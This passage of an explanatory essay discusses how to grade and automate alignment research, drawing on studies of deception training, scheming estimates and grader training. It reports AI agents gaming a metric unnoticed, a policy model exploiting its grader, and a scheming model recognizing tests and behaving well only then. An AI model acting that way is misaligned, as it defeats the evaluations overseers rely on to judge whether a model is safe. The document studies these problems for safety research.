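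Sycophancy, a neighboring failure, would have been an even worse guide. Chen and colleagues ran one sycophancy search in which the agents could create any training data but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The AAR's winning method for deception was also supervised fine-tuning, and it closed 82%. The target models were different, and one sycophancy benchmark barely moved, which greatly lowers the score under the scoring rule. Still, both failures involve giving in to a user, so a grader could reasonably have treated one as a near case for the other. In this example, near cases were much more useful for finding a flaw than for predicting a score.

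### When nobody knows how past cases turned out

The forecast could at least be compared with a measured result. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research doesn't allow such a comparison, so automating it could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI agent sabotages the work.

It starts from a laboratory's ultimate need to estimate the probability that its next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). The laboratory can't safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on models with planted faults, and judge how strongly each result bears on that probability. People are systematically bad at some of these judgments, and practice doesn't help if nobody finds out who was right.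 Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among these hard-to-supervise tasks, so grading alignment proposals is often one too.

The laboratory then has to combine its evidence, and it can make a mistake here even if every individual result is correct. Suppose it starts with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming, and each of three tests would miss a schemer 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently and honest models always pass, passing all three lowers the estimate to 0.025%. If there is also a 5% chance that a schemer would recognize all three as tests and behave well, the estimate falls only to about 1.3%, which is about 50 times as high.

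Counting two copies of a model as independent witnesses is a small-scale version of the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be common in automated research because agents with the same weights and training tend to make the same errors.

They also expect AI errors to be harder for people to spot. Training rewards work that convinces reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents may also produce arguments that people can't follow, or so much work that no one can trace what its parts have in common.

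Other fields have recovered from such errors through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. In alignment, a laboratory might release a dangerous model before any experiment exposed the mistake.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, near cases could do harm on these problems because a grader couldn't tell which past safety judgments were correct. Models with planted faults are a partial exception. Researchers know what is wrong with them, but Africa and Mani leave open whether planted faults resemble natural ones.

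Reviewers can miss problems even when a task has a numerical score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another run, the agents reached the top of the metric almost immediately, which the researchers hadn't intended, so the score could no longer distinguish good work from better.

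### Replies to the argument

In an online discussion of a summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter expects people to distrust AI-generated research rather than be misled by it. The commenter suggests that millions of AI papers might shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones, so the main harm would be wasted work, not false confidence. This seems plausible for researchers who have seen many bad results, but it is less reassuring about a company that wants to release a product and has a lot of favorable evidence.

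An engineer who tests physical systems such as machines and vehicles argues that part of the problem is easier than it looks. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests cover, and add new kinds of situation as they discover them. This replaces one overall judgment with many checks, each of which leaves a record a grader could use. The engineer accepts that this doesn't help combine correlated evidence, and that it works least well when a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

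Another commenter thinks Bowkis and colleagues say too little about how researchers frame a problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the risks of mortgage investments from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their models fitted the cases they had, and more cases from the same period wouldn't have helped. Autopilots flew aircraft into the ground while working exactly as specified. Specialists outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

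This reply poses a problem for the two-part rule because it uses far sources, finance and aviation, to judge a plan for alignment research, and they reveal a weakness that near cases might share. For instance, a grader who sees only earlier consistency training might never ask whether agreement between answers is the right thing to reward. However, the evidence is two stories chosen because they fit, and nobody has measured how often far sources lead to false alarms.

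Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his earlier essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He argues that AI agents could do a lot of experimental work on evaluation, such as testing ways to supervise models or detect scheming, and that better evaluation would make the harder research easier to judge. For example, an agent could plant known errors in research reports and measure which graders find them. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that someone still has to judge whether graders who find planted errors also find real ones.

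### A model as expert critic

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how a weaker grader could learn from a small number of expert reviews. The study used about 360 project proposals from two training programs for alignment researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment for each proposal. Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a human expert, wrote a detailed critique of each plan and scored it.

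Training Haiku directly on Opus's scores raised those scores by 18 points but took on the order of 100,000 plans, more than human experts could ever review. Ye and Benton therefore had a copy of Haiku do most of the grading. They tried several ways of teaching it to grade like Opus and measured how much of the 18-point gain each method achieved.

| How the Haiku grader learned | Share of the gain |
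|---|---|
| Opus's grading instructions only | 39% |
| A scoring guide based on Opus's critiques | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert reviews |
| Fine-tuning on Opus's critiques | 100%, with 10 times fewer expert reviews |

With instructions only, Opus's scores rose at first and then fell as Haiku learned to score well with its own grader. The 39% comes from stopping just before they fell, which required checks by the expert.

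Ye and Benton also put Opus's critiques of earlier plans into the grader's prompt. These are near cases with verdicts instead of results. Adding five examples was largely ineffective. In another version, the prompt included two to six critiques of plans for the same project, which are about as near as cases can be, but there was still no improvement.

This is evidence against simply showing a grader a few near cases. It fits the forecasting studies, in which fine-tuning on thousands of past results probably helped more than looking up a few. But Ye and Benton measured how much training against the grader improved the plans, not how accurately the grader ranked them. Haiku had many chances to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so a grader could have become more accurate on ordinary plans and still failed this test. Long lists of measured results, which helped Claude Opus 5 a lot in forecasting,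 might also work better than a few opinions.

Even the full 18-point gain measures only Opus's approval of the plans, not whether the experiments would have worked. A grader that copies an expert perfectly will also copy the expert's mistakes.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole two-part rule on alignment proposals. Chen and colleagues changed what agents proposed, by filtering out unsurprising methods and varying the starting ideas, while Ye and Benton changed what the grader saw. Neither study varied both or compared near sources with far ones.

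Lying under pressure would be a good problem for a small direct test, because training runs are short and the benchmarks already exist. An experimenter could vary the sources and the graders' cases, and add some proposals with known flaws, such as the original auditing method, which rewards a consistent liar. If the two-part rule is right, graders who have read about earlier consistency training should reject the flawed proposals more often than graders who have read about auditing, without rejecting the unusual proposals that turn out to work.
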